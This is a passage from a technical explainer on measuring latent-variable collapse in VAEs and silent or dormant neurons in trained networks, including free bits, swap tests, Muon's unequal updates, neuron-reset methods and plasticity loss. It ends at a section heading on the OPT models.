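Only two variables pass the threshold for being active, although the decoder uses three. This is harmless for most purposes, because setting the decoder's weight on $z_3$ to zero would lower the average log-likelihood by only about six millionths of a nat. But in a model with 1,000 latent variables like $z_3$, those variables would together carry 2.5 nats of information about each input, and none would pass the threshold.

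Cutoffs on different scales can also classify the same latent variable differently. In this model, $A_j = 0.01$ corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. A latent variable whose direction has a data variance of 1.015 is therefore active by the usual threshold but collapsed under a KL cutoff of 0.01 nats.

Burda and colleagues justify their threshold by observing that $A_j$ fell into two widely separated groups in every model they examined, so any threshold in the gap would have given the same count. They also removed the inactive variables, which changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats in all cases. An auditor can repeat both checks, starting with a histogram of $\log A_j$. If there is no gap, the count depends on the threshold, and a sorted list of values is more informative than the count.

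The count also depends on how the model was trained. Burda and colleagues trained a model with 50 latent variables on MNIST. It had 19 active variables when trained as an ordinary VAE and 25 when trained on a tighter bound that uses 50 samples per input. So a low count doesn't prove that the data have no further structure to encode.

### Active, passive and mixed variables

*Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2023) classifies latent variables by the encoder's variance. On every input, the variance is near 1 for a passive variable and near 0 for an active one. A mixed variable is passive on some inputs and active on others. In practice, a variable counts as passive or active if its average variance is within 0.1 of 1 or 0, respectively, and its variance changes little between inputs. All other variables count as mixed.

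This definition of "active" is much stricter than the one based on $A_j$. In the linear model, $z_1$ and $z_2$ would both count as mixed because their posterior variances, 0.25 and 0.667, are too far from zero, even though neither variance changes across inputs. A "mixed" label therefore doesn't show that a variable switches on and off, and the engineer has to check how its variance changes across inputs.

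People who use a VAE to summarise data usually keep the encoder's means and discard the random draws. Locatello and colleagues had found that the means of different latent variables were more correlated with one another than the draws were. Bonheme and Grzes used the classification to explain why. They analysed 9,000 models from that study, covering five types of VAE, six image datasets, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds. The difference in correlation between means and draws grew with the number of passive variables, and mostly disappeared when they excluded those variables.

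A passive variable's mean stays close to zero but fluctuates slightly, and training does not prevent these fluctuations from correlating with another variable. Correlation ignores scale, so it can be high even when the fluctuations are tiny. Sampling adds noise with variance 1, which is much larger than the fluctuations, so a sampled value correlates only weakly. In the linear model, the mean of $z_3$ has a standard deviation of only 0.07 but correlates perfectly with the data along its direction, while a random draw of $z_3$ has a correlation of 0.07.

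A classifier trained on a latent variable can find information in it even when the decoder ignores that variable. Bonheme and Grzes tested this with a model of dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. Classifiers given samples of the passive variables, which the decoder ignores, performed at chance level. Classifiers given the means of those variables could recover some information about the images, and more of it as regularisation increased. Bonheme and Grzes recommend removing passive variables before passing the means to any method that is sensitive to correlated inputs.

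### Collapse on only some inputs

An average over inputs can hide large differences between them. Suppose a latent variable has mean 3 and variance 0.25 on 0.5% of inputs and matches the prior on the rest. Its KL divergence is 4.8 nats on the rare inputs and 0.024 nats on average, and $A_j$ is 0.045. The average KL divergence and $A_j$ both exceed 0.01, so the variable appears to be in use. But it counts as collapsed under a criterion that requires the KL divergence to be below a cutoff on at least 99% of inputs, because it matches the prior on 99.5% of them.

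The opposite mistake is to overlook a collapse that affects only one kind of input. An average of 0.5 nats could come from 1 nat on every daytime photograph and 0 on an equal number of night-time ones. Song and colleagues argue that no single tolerance works for all inputs, because some need almost no latent information for a good reconstruction and others need a lot. A single tolerance therefore misses collapse on complex inputs and raises false alarms on simple ones.

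The proposed tolerance $\epsilon(x)$ depends on the input, but the formal definition gives every point in the dataset the same tolerance and lowers it only for inputs further away. The definition also leaves the exact form of $\epsilon(x)$ open, so it can't be used as a test without further choices. An auditor can instead divide the held-out data into meaningful groups and report the KL divergence for each group, along with its spread. This works only if the held-out data include the groups that matter.

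### How remedies distort the measurements

Many models are trained with a remedy for collapse, and some remedies raise the KL divergence directly. KL annealing distorts early readings because the loss penalizes encoded information less until the weight on the KL term reaches its final value. Readings are reliable only after the KL divergence has settled at that final weight.

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues introduced another remedy, free bits, in *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016). In its simplest form, it replaces each variable's average KL divergence in the objective with

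$$\max(\mathrm{KL}_j, \lambda)$$

The penalty is then the same whether a variable carries no information or $\lambda$ nats, so the encoder can use up to $\lambda$ nats without increasing it. According to the paper, each variable does carry at least $\lambda$ nats in practice, because more information generally improves reconstruction. The formula alone does not guarantee this. The penalty is flat below $\lambda$, so if the decoder ignores a variable in that range, the encoder receives no gradient for it from either the penalty or the reconstruction term, and the variable's KL divergence can stay where it is.

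*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a puzzle-solving model in which groups of latent values stopped being useful once their KL divergence reached zero. The developers added a mechanism to keep the KL divergence above a minimum, but they doubted it helped because they had never seen a group recover.

*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that when the allowance applies to the total KL divergence, a few latent variables usually account for most of it and the others carry little useful information. A softer version in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) adjusts the weight on the KL term during training, raising it when the KL divergence is well above a target and lowering it when it is below. A KL divergence close to the target then mainly reflects the engineer's choice of target.

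A tied posterior variance, in which every input shares the same encoder variance, can be even more misleading. If the engineer fixes that variance at 0.25, the KL divergence can't fall below 0.32 nats, even if the mean is zero on every input. The active-units statistic would then be zero, correctly indicating that the latent variable is unused. If the shared variance is learned instead, it can rise to 1, and the KL divergence can fall to zero.

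Good performance on a task does not show whether the decoder uses the extra information. *Latent Variable Model for Multi-modal Translation* (2018) tested free bits in a system that learns translation with the help of images. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, stayed between 38.1 and 38.4 for free-bits allowances of 0, 1, 2 and 4, then fell to 35.7 at 8. The differences up to 4 are about the size of the reported variation in each score, so the decoder could be using the extra information without benefit or ignoring it.

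### Swapping latent variables between inputs

The direct test of the decoder is to give it the wrong latent value. For each held-out input $x$, the auditor draws $z$ from the encoder and records $\log p(x|z)$. The auditor then replaces $z_j$ with $z'_j$, the value drawn for another randomly chosen input, and leaves the other latent variables alone. The average loss is

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z) - \log p(x|z_{-j}, z'_j)\big]$$

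where $z_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $z_j$. If the decoder ignores $z_j$, the loss is zero no matter how large the KL divergence is. In the linear model it equals $w^2/\sigma^2$, which gives 3 nats for $z_1$, 0.5 for $z_2$, 0.005 for $z_3$ and 0 for $z_4$.

Values from other inputs make better replacements than draws from the prior. The encoder described earlier gives a variable mean 1 and variance 1 on every input, so the variable carries no information. Draws from the prior have mean 0, so they would shift the decoder's output and could still reduce the likelihood. Swapped values have the same distribution as the originals, so on average the likelihood does not change. The choice of replacement mattered in the same way for the constant neuron B.

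In *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026), the KL divergence of the latent variable settled above zero after a warm-up period. Drawing the variable from the prior produced distinct but plausible movements, and disturbing it partway through a movement changed the phase of the motion. These results show that the decoder responds to the variable. Showing that the encoder's value for a particular movement suits that movement better than the value for another movement would require comparing the movement's likelihood under each value.

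The swap test has some pitfalls:

- If two latent variables carry the same information, swapping one at a time can underestimate their importance. The auditor should also swap them together.
- A swap can create a combination of values that the decoder never met in training, and the loss then overstates what the variable contributes. Swapping between similar inputs reduces this problem.
- In a text model, earlier tokens may already reveal what the latent variable encodes. The loss can then be concentrated in a few tokens, and an average over the whole text will make it look negligible.

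### Discrete codes

Some models choose each latent value from a finite list of codes, called a codebook. Codebook collapse occurs when the encoder selects only a few of them. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k f_k \log f_k\Big)$$

where $f_k$ is the share of selections that go to code $k$. If a codebook has 1,000 codes and the encoder uses 10 of them equally often, the perplexity is 10. If one code takes 91% of selections and nine others take 1% each, ten codes still appear but the perplexity is only 1.65.

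A high perplexity doesn't show that the codes carry information about the input. An encoder that ignores the input and picks among 1,000 codes at random has a perplexity of 1,000. The swap test also works for discrete codes, and it would show no loss in this case.

### Latent variables in large language models

Recent language models are harder cases because their decoders predict text well without any latent variable. In *The Free Transformer* (Meta, 2025), Fleuret added one to transformers with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. For each token, the model receives one of 65,536 codes at its middle layer. An encoder that sees the whole text chooses the codes during training, and they are uniformly random when the model writes new text. Fleuret used free bits with an allowance of between a quarter of a bit and 2 bits per token.

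Perplexity would give almost no information about this model. A uniform choice among 65,536 codes has an entropy of 16 bits. If the KL divergence is at most half a bit, the encoder's choice has an entropy of at least 15.5 bits, so the codebook perplexity would exceed 46,000 even if the decoder ignored every code.

Fleuret tested latent use on a small model trained on artificial strings. Each string had 64 characters, mostly underscores, with a block of eight identical letters at a random position and exclamation marks scattered as noise. He generated groups of strings from the same prompt, either with new latent codes for each string or with one set shared by the whole group. With an allowance of 1/64 bit per token, sharing the codes made no visible difference. At 1/8 bit, strings with shared codes had the block in nearly the same place, and at 1 bit they also shared much of the noise. At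 8 bits, the codes held the entire string and generation failed.

These results fit the amount of information needed to locate the block. Specifying one of its 57 possible positions takes 5.8 bits. Over 64 characters, an allowance of 1/64 bit per token provides about 1 bit in total, which is too little, while 1/8 bit per token provides about 8, which is enough.

The evidence for the large models is less direct. The KL divergence quickly fell below the allowance and stayed there. Raising the allowance by 1.2 nats, from the lowest setting to the highest, changed the cross-entropy (the average loss per predicted token) by only about 0.01 nats. The cross-entropy was about 2 nats in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger. The decoder therefore gained very little from the larger allowance.

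Even so, some benchmark scores improved. After training on a trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model with a half-bit allowance scored 29.9% on HumanEval+, a programming test, against 26.8% for the standard transformer. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it scored 62.3% against 59.2%. It also used 3.1% more computation and parameters. Fleuret reports no swap test on the large models, which could show how much their predictions depend on the codes. Heavy use would not necessarily be a good sign, because with an allowance of 4 bits, the encoder passed the tokens themselves through the codes and benchmark performance collapsed.

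Whether a KL divergence counts as collapse can depend on the unit. *E-MoE* (2026) compares two diffusion language models, its own and VADD. VADD's KL divergence fell to about 0.14 nats per token despite annealing, which the paper describes as close to collapse. The KL divergence for E-MoE's discrete latent variable settled at about 0.65 nats, with a lower reconstruction loss. But 0.14 nats per token adds up to 18 nats over a 128-token passage, and the per-token figure is close to the quarter-bit allowance (0.17 nats) in Fleuret's experiments. E-MoE's lower reconstruction loss is stronger evidence in its favor than the KL divergence alone.

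The prior may also depend on the prompt or other context. A KL divergence near zero then means that the latent variable adds almost nothing to what the context provides. The active-units statistic can be high only because the context varies. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) argues that a context-dependent prior makes free bits unnecessary, because training can reduce the KL divergence by moving the prior towards the encoder's output.

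That argument does not hold for every model. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) gave pretrained Qwen2.5 models a latent variable with a prior that depends on the problem. The variable was meant to represent the strategy behind a solution, such as the choice of sorting algorithm. Standard training preserved the quality of the solutions but left the variable largely unused. The pretrained model could already produce the right distribution of answers without the variable, so ignoring it was an optimal outcome from the start. Simple classifiers could still identify the strategy from the model's hidden activations, so the network did represent the strategy, but not in the latent variable.

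Altabaa and Lafferty then changed the objective to put more weight on tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, where a choice of strategy is likely to show. To test this, they drew a latent value for one problem, reused it on a related problem, and checked whether both solutions followed the same strategy. They did so more often than with standard training, but putting the extra weight on easily predicted tokens instead reduced the agreement. The tasks were synthetic, with strategies that a program could recognise. The same latent value could also stand for different strategies in different kinds of task, so testing what a value means requires reusing it on problems of the same kind.

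## Why neurons fall silent during training

A neuron that is active at the start of training can fall silent because of one large weight change, because the optimizer gives it almost no updates, because training penalises activity, or because the targets keep changing. It usually stays silent, because a silent neuron receives little or no gradient.

### The ReLU trap

A ReLU neuron with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and pre-activation $z = 0.5x + 0.1$ is active on every input, since $z$ lies between 0.1 and 0.6. If a batch of training data produces a bias gradient of 10, the next step, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the bias by 1, to −0.9. (The weight would also change in that step, but this example leaves it at 0.5.) Now $z$ lies between −0.9 and −0.4, so the output is zero for every $x$. The slope of ReLU is zero there too, so the weight and the bias no longer receive any gradient.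 The outgoing weights receive none either, as with neuron A in the first section.

The neuron can recover only if something else changes. In a deep network, $x$ comes from an earlier layer that is still training, so $x$ could rise above 1.8 and make the neuron fire again. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the weights of any dead unit stay frozen unless its inputs shift in a suitable direction.

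Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, doesn't reactivate this neuron. If it multiplies the weight and the bias by the same factor, $z$ moves toward zero but keeps its sign. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that decay shrinks a dormant neuron's weights with no gradient to counteract it. Momentum can make the problem worse, because an optimizer with momentum follows a running average of past gradients and may keep lowering the bias for several steps after the gradient has reached zero.

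A GELU neuron with the same weights would still receive a gradient. The slope of GELU is about 0.20 at $z = -0.4$ and −0.06 at $z = -0.9$, but only about −0.000007 at $z = -5$, so a neuron that far down is effectively stuck. GELU has its lowest point near $z = -0.75$. To the left of that point the slope is negative, so a gradient step to raise the output lowers $z$ further, towards the range where the output is close to zero.

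In a gated unit, the gradient for each of the two sets of incoming weights depends on the other set. In SwiGLU, the output is $s(g)\,u$, where $s(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$ and $g$ and $u$ are the two weighted sums. The gradient for $u$ contains the factor $s(g)$, and the gradient for $g$ contains the factor $s'(g)\,u$. At $g = -10$, $s(g)$ is about −0.0005 and its slope is about −0.0004, so both sets of weights nearly stop changing. With ReLU in place of $s$, both sets stop changing completely if $g$ is negative on every input.

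Weights can also freeze when the activation function has no flat region. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes Zilly and colleagues' proposal that a neuron is "mutually frozen" when its incoming and outgoing weights are both close to zero. Each set of weights scales the gradient of the other, so both change very slowly. Neuron C in the first section was not mutually frozen because its incoming weights were large.

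### Unequal updates under Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as the others. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, works on a layer's weights as a single matrix. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can leave some neurons with almost no updates. The paper lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 among the large models trained with Muon, so the problem could be widespread.

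Let $M$ be the running average of the gradients for a layer's incoming weights, with one row for each of $m$ neurons and one column for each of $n$ inputs. Its singular value decomposition is $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which give the strength of the gradient along each direction. Muon drops $\Sigma$ and changes the weights by

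$$\Delta W = -\eta\, UV^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. All the directions now have the same strength, but the rows can still have very different lengths. The leverage of row $i$ is

$$\ell_i = \|U_i\|^2$$

which equals the squared length of row $i$ in $UV^\top$. If $M$ has more rows than columns and no singular value is zero, the leverages add up to $n$, so the average is $n/m$.

Suppose three neurons share one input and $M$ is the column (3, 4, 0.01). Its length is almost exactly 5, so the update is about (0.6, 0.8, 0.002) times the learning rate. The leverages are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.000004, and their average is 1/3. The third neuron's gradient and update are both 300 times smaller than the first neuron's. If these gradients were steady, Adam would move all three weights by about the same amount.

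Dewulf and colleagues prove a general limit,

$$\ell_i \le \frac{\|M_i\|^2}{\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

where $\|M_i\|$ is the length of row $i$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ the smallest singular value. In the example this is $0.01^2/5^2$, which is exactly the third neuron's leverage. The limit means little when $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny. Add a second input that produces a gradient only for the third neuron, so that the rows of $M$ are (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 0.01). The singular values are 5 and 0.01, Muon replaces both with 1, and the rows of the update become (0.6, 0), (0.8, 0) and (0, 1). The third neuron now gets the largest update of all. Its update stayed small in the first case because the stronger neurons already used the only available direction.

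Exact orthogonalization gives every row of a matrix the same length if the matrix is square or has more columns than rows. The incoming matrices of a feed-forward block usually have several times more neurons (rows) than inputs (columns), so their row lengths can differ. Mixture-of-experts models split the block into many small blocks and use only a few of them per token, and each small matrix can be wide enough to avoid this problem.

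Small updates to a neuron may also keep its later updates small. Dewulf and colleagues suggest that the outgoing weights of a low-leverage neuron receive little gradient and so change little. If those weights stay small, they pass only a weak gradient back to the incoming weights. The experiments show the unequal updates directly, but the role of the outgoing weights remains a hypothesis.

In the paper's transformers trained with Muon, the leverages split into two groups, one near $n/m$ and one near zero, and the neurons with the lowest leverage never recovered. The paper calls a neuron dead if its gradients and updates both stay small throughout training, which is closer to what the first section calls "unable to learn" than to "silent". The paper also reports dead neurons in released models trained with Muon.

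One remedy, U-NorMuon, rescales the rows of the update to equal length after orthogonalization. It removed the dead neurons in all of the paper's training runs but makes the columns less perpendicular. Aurora, the paper's preferred optimizer, alternates between equalizing the row lengths and orthogonalizing the matrix, typically two or three times. In the three-neuron example, it would approach an update of 0.577 for each neuron.

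The optimizer comparison used models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The averages cover eight benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Optimizer | Average, 340M (%) | Average, 1.1B (%) | MMLU, 1.1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 | 29.7 |
| U-NorMuon | 45.8 | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 | 38.8 |

Aurora has the best average at both sizes, but these are its developers' own tests. At 1.1 billion parameters, nearly all of the gain comes from MMLU. On the other seven benchmarks, Aurora averages 59.8% and Muon 59.7%. U-NorMuon also prevents dead neurons, but it scored slightly below Muon at this size. In the smaller model, U-NorMuon lowered validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561. The experiments provide good evidence that Muon produces neurons that barely learn, but weaker evidence that those neurons reduce the model's performance much.

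### Penalties on activity

Some developers want most neurons to be inactive on any given token, because a program can skip the multiplications for inactive neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with ReLU gates and added an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a coefficient times the average absolute activation over all feed-forward neurons and tokens.

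The penalty on activations pushes every active neuron towards zero, while the prediction loss preserves activations that help the model. Once a neuron is at zero on every input, neither term gives it a gradient, so it stays at zero even if it would have become useful later. Sparse autoencoders lose features in a related way.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Cetin and colleagues recommend a penalty coefficient of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. At this setting, an average of 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on a token, compared with 911 without the penalty. More than 30% of the neurons were dead, and the share rose with the coefficient. Most died within about the first 1,000 training steps. Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it never fires during one step of about a million tokens. By the reasoning in the first section, this shows only that the neuron fires on fewer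 than roughly three in a million tokens, although they describe such neurons as permanently inactive.

Performance was only slightly worse with the penalty. Mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%, and cross-entropy rose from 2.255 to 2.297. Cetin and colleagues then tried to revive the dead neurons. After every training step, they took each set of gate weights that gave only negative values, shrank it by 10% and added a little random noise. This almost eliminated dead neurons. Accuracy was 46.6% and cross-entropy 2.298, practically the same as before, so losing 30% of the neurons explains little or none of the rise in cross-entropy. A longer training run might make better use of the extra neurons.

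The timing of the penalty also mattered. In another run, they trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty and raised it gradually over the next 5,000. Hardly any neurons died, even though the final coefficient was 15 times the recommended one. But the model ended with 108 active neurons per token in each layer, so the delay also removed much of the sparsity.

### Changing targets and the dormant-neuron score

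In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards of its actions. DQN, a standard agent, trains a network to predict the total future reward of each possible action. The training target is the reward just received plus the network's own prediction for the next situation, so the targets change as the network improves.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that more and more neurons fall silent in such agents. They score neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons by

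$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the reference data. A neuron is τ-dormant if $s_i \le \tau$. The paper says the scores in a layer sum to 1, but by this formula they average 1.

| Neuron | Average activation | Score | Dormant at τ = 0 | Dormant at τ = 0.1 |
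|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | no | no |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.95 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

The layer's mean activation here is 2. If the first neuron's activation rises from 6 to 100, the mean rises to 25.5 and the second neuron's score falls from 0.95 to 0.07. The second neuron then counts as dormant at τ = 0.1, although its activation has not changed. This can't happen at τ = 0, because only a completely silent neuron has a score of zero.

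Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to look for the cause. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily while DQN agents learned to play Atari games. To separate the effect of changing targets from other features of reinforcement learning, they trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training. When they periodically shuffled the labels, the number rose, with a sharp increase at each shuffle.

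An agent's inputs also change as it explores, so the researchers trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games. The number of dormant neurons still rose with the usual moving targets, but fell with fixed random targets. Both experiments suggest that the moving targets cause neurons to go dormant. In further tests, making more updates per game step produced more dormant neurons, while doubling or quadrupling the network's width left the percentage about the same. Replacing ReLU with another activation function reduced the number only slightly.

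Most neurons that became dormant stayed dormant. Sokar and colleagues pruned every neuron that became dormant, and the agents' scores did not drop, so these neurons were not helping the agents with their current games. Their dormancy may still limit what the network can learn later.

Their remedy, ReDo (for "recycling dormant neurons"), checks all layers for dormant neurons at regular intervals. It gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If τ = 0, the reset leaves the network's output unchanged, because the neuron contributes nothing immediately before or after it. The outgoing weights can then grow, as neuron C's could. In most experiments they used τ = 0.1, which worked better than 0 or 0.025, so ReDo also recycled some weakly active neurons.

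ReDo prevented the drop in performance that DQN agents normally show when they make many updates per game step. On 17 Atari games, it did better than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole layer. Recycling random neurons, or the most active ones, made performance collapse.

### Scoring neurons by gradient

The dormancy score works best in simple ReLU networks. As the first section described, Liu and colleagues found that it picked the wrong neurons in a network with layer normalisation and residual paths. Their alternative, GraMa, keeps the form of the score but replaces activations with gradients:

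$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |\nabla_{h_i} L(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |\nabla_{h_k} L(x)|}$$

Here $L$ is the training loss. Training computes these gradients anyway, so the score takes very little extra computation. ReGraMa resets low-scoring neurons the same way ReDo does.

The formula uses the gradient at the neuron's output, $h_i$, but Liu and colleagues' proof that a silent ReLU neuron scores zero uses the gradient at $z$. Implementations should use the gradient at $z$, for the reason given for neuron A in the first section. A neuron with a low score isn't always stuck, since a newly reset neuron scores zero but can soon start learning, like neuron C.

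In simple ReLU networks, the two reset methods gave similar improvements. The results differed in more complex ones:

- On four simulated walking and standing tasks, agents with a residual network scored higher with ReGraMa than with ReDo. When Liu and colleagues made the network twice as large, ReDo lowered the scores, while ReGraMa still raised them.
- With a diffusion model as the agent's policy, ReDo brought only marginal gains on two tasks, and ReGraMa did better.
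- With tanh or sigmoid activations, ReDo sometimes did worse than no resets at all. ReGraMa did better, although under tanh the share of inactive neurons still grew.

Most of these comparisons average only four runs, and none involves a large transformer, but they show that a reset rule can fail because it selects the wrong neurons. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports a similar result for teams of agents, where ReDo and another reset method worked better when they chose neurons by the paper's own criterion than by dormancy.

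Liu and colleagues also followed 1,000 neurons with low gradient scores, and none recovered during the rest of training. Neurons can recover in other settings. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* reports that the number of dead units jumps immediately after a change of task, and that some then become active again.

### Do silent neurons cause the loss of plasticity?

A network loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning new things. This differs from forgetting because the network may still perform its old tasks well. Silent neurons are a plausible cause because they reduce the number of weights that training can change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that researchers first attributed the loss to silent neurons, and cites Sokar and colleagues and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Dohare and colleagues. Dohare's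 group proposed continual backpropagation, a training method that regularly reinitialises neurons with low activity.

Sokar and colleagues tested how dormant neurons affect learning by training a DQN agent with many of them to imitate a better agent. Its performance got worse during training, while a newly initialised network kept improving. The old network had clearly lost plasticity, but it also differed from the new one in other ways, such as the size of its weights.

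ReDo's success is better evidence, because ReDo changes the suspected neurons and leaves most of the network alone. But a reset both makes a neuron active and gives it new random weights, and either change could help. The failure of random recycling doesn't show which change helps, because random recycling also destroys neurons that the agent needs.

Several broader comparisons count against silent neurons as the general explanation for loss of plasticity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) examined the number of saturated units, the size of the weights and other proposed causes. For each, it constructed some learning problems in which the quantity rose with plasticity and others in which it fell as plasticity rose. The paper favours an explanation based on the loss landscape, which is how the error varies with the weights. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for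 Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no earlier explanation, including dormant neurons, could account for the loss of plasticity in all its experiments.

A network can also lose plasticity while its neurons remain active. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two mechanisms besides dormancy. Adam's running averages can be out of date when the task changes, and the effective learning rate can fall. The effective learning rate can fall in a network with layer normalisation, where a step of a given size has less effect once the weights have grown. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* adds "zombie units", which are always on and therefore linear, like neuron E. They pass gradients well, but a network with too many of them can represent only simple functions.

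Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) provide the most relevant evidence for language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings (the table of token vectors), on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle of eight, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned Vietnamese.

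Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, although the effect was fairly small. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter one. The optimizer was reset for each language, so out-of-date averages can't explain the decline. A fitted curve predicts that a billion-parameter model would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates from models less than a third of that size.

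Dormancy did not consistently track the loss of plasticity, the decline in a model's ability to learn. At a dormancy threshold of τ = 0.01, the share of dormant neurons rose in the models with 53 and 106 million parameters. More than 95% of neurons were dormant in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, and nearly 80% in one layer of the larger model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three, the share stopped rising after the fifth cycle while the ability to learn kept getting worse. Very diffuse or very concentrated attention in the attention heads did not consistently track the decline either.

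The 95% figure is also easy to misread. These models use GELU, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues warn against treating dormant neurons as completely inactive. And because the score is relative, the figure means only that fewer than 5% of the neurons account for at least 99% of the layer's total activation. This could happen because most neurons became quiet, or because a few became extremely active, as in the four-neuron example. Comparing each neuron's average activation before and after would distinguish the two.

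Weight size is also an ambiguous sign. Researchers often see weights grow as plasticity declines, but weight decay shrinks the weights of neurons that receive no gradient. As *Load Balancing Neurons* observes, the average weight size therefore partly reflects how much of the network is still active. The average could stay steady while weights grow in some neurons and shrink in others.

Changing targets probably contribute to the loss of plasticity, but they aren't necessary for it. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found that the loss is less serious when tasks change gradually. But when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of their smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, these lost plasticity too. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion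 when the languages alternated.

A network in which nearly all neurons are dead can't learn, so silence can cause a loss of plasticity if it is widespread enough. But in the 12-million-parameter model, learning deteriorated without any further rise in dormancy, and Cetin and colleagues' transformers performed almost normally with 30% of their neurons dead. The number of silent neurons in a finished model is therefore a poor guide to how well it would learn something new. A more reliable test is to train a copy of the model on unfamiliar data and compare its progress with that of an earlier checkpoint.

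## How to count silent neurons and unused directions in a trained model

To find the silent neurons in a trained model, an investigator runs varied data through it and records how strongly and how often each neuron activates. Neurons that appear silent are candidates for the removal tests in the next section. The same recordings can also show that a layer leaves some directions unused, even when all of its neurons are active.

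### The procedure

1. Choose reference data from many sources, such as encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and mathematics. Include whole documents, starting from the first token.
2. Run the model on the data. A plain count needs only forward passes, with no gradients.
3. For each neuron, record the largest absolute activation, the mean absolute activation, the share of tokens on which it fires, and the standard deviation.
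4. Call a neuron silent if it falls below a stated threshold.
5. Repeat the count on data from other sources and compare the lists.
6. Report the result for each layer, with the data, the number of tokens and documents, and the threshold.

Step 3 takes little memory, because the program can update five running totals per neuron and discard the activations. For a model with 524,288 neurons, the totals come to about 2.6 million numbers, compared with about ten trillion if the program stored every activation for 20 million tokens.

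An invented example shows why one statistic is not enough. Five neurons make up a layer, and the sample has a million tokens.

| Neuron | Largest activation | Mean | Share of tokens above zero | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| G | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| H | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.005 |
| J | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| K | 6 | 0.5 | 20% | 1.2 |

If we count a neuron as silent when its largest activation is below 0.05, F and H are silent. The dormancy score from the previous section uses the mean activation instead. With τ = 0.1, it would also include G, because the layer's mean is 2.1 and G's mean is below 0.21. But G fires strongly on one token in the sample, and someone looking for hidden behaviour would want to know that. The largest activation is therefore a safer way to identify silent neurons.

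Both rules count J as active, and only its standard deviation shows that it never varies. Real models have units like J. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares language, vision, protein and genomic models, describes layers in which some channels have large, nearly constant values on every token.

The rule based on the largest activation can be written as

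$$\text{silent share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{m_i \le \epsilon\}$$

where $m_i$ is the largest absolute activation of neuron $i$, $\epsilon$ is the threshold, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this formula to the features of sparse autoencoders over windows of ten to fifty million tokens. It also reports a count for each single batch, but calls that count noisy because it often marks rare features as dead.

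The same paper defines a recovery rate, the share of units silent in one window that activate in the next. An investigator can use this rate for step 5. If 1,000 neurons are silent on encyclopedia text and 150 of them fire on code, the recovery rate is 15%, so the first sample was too narrow.

### The OPT models

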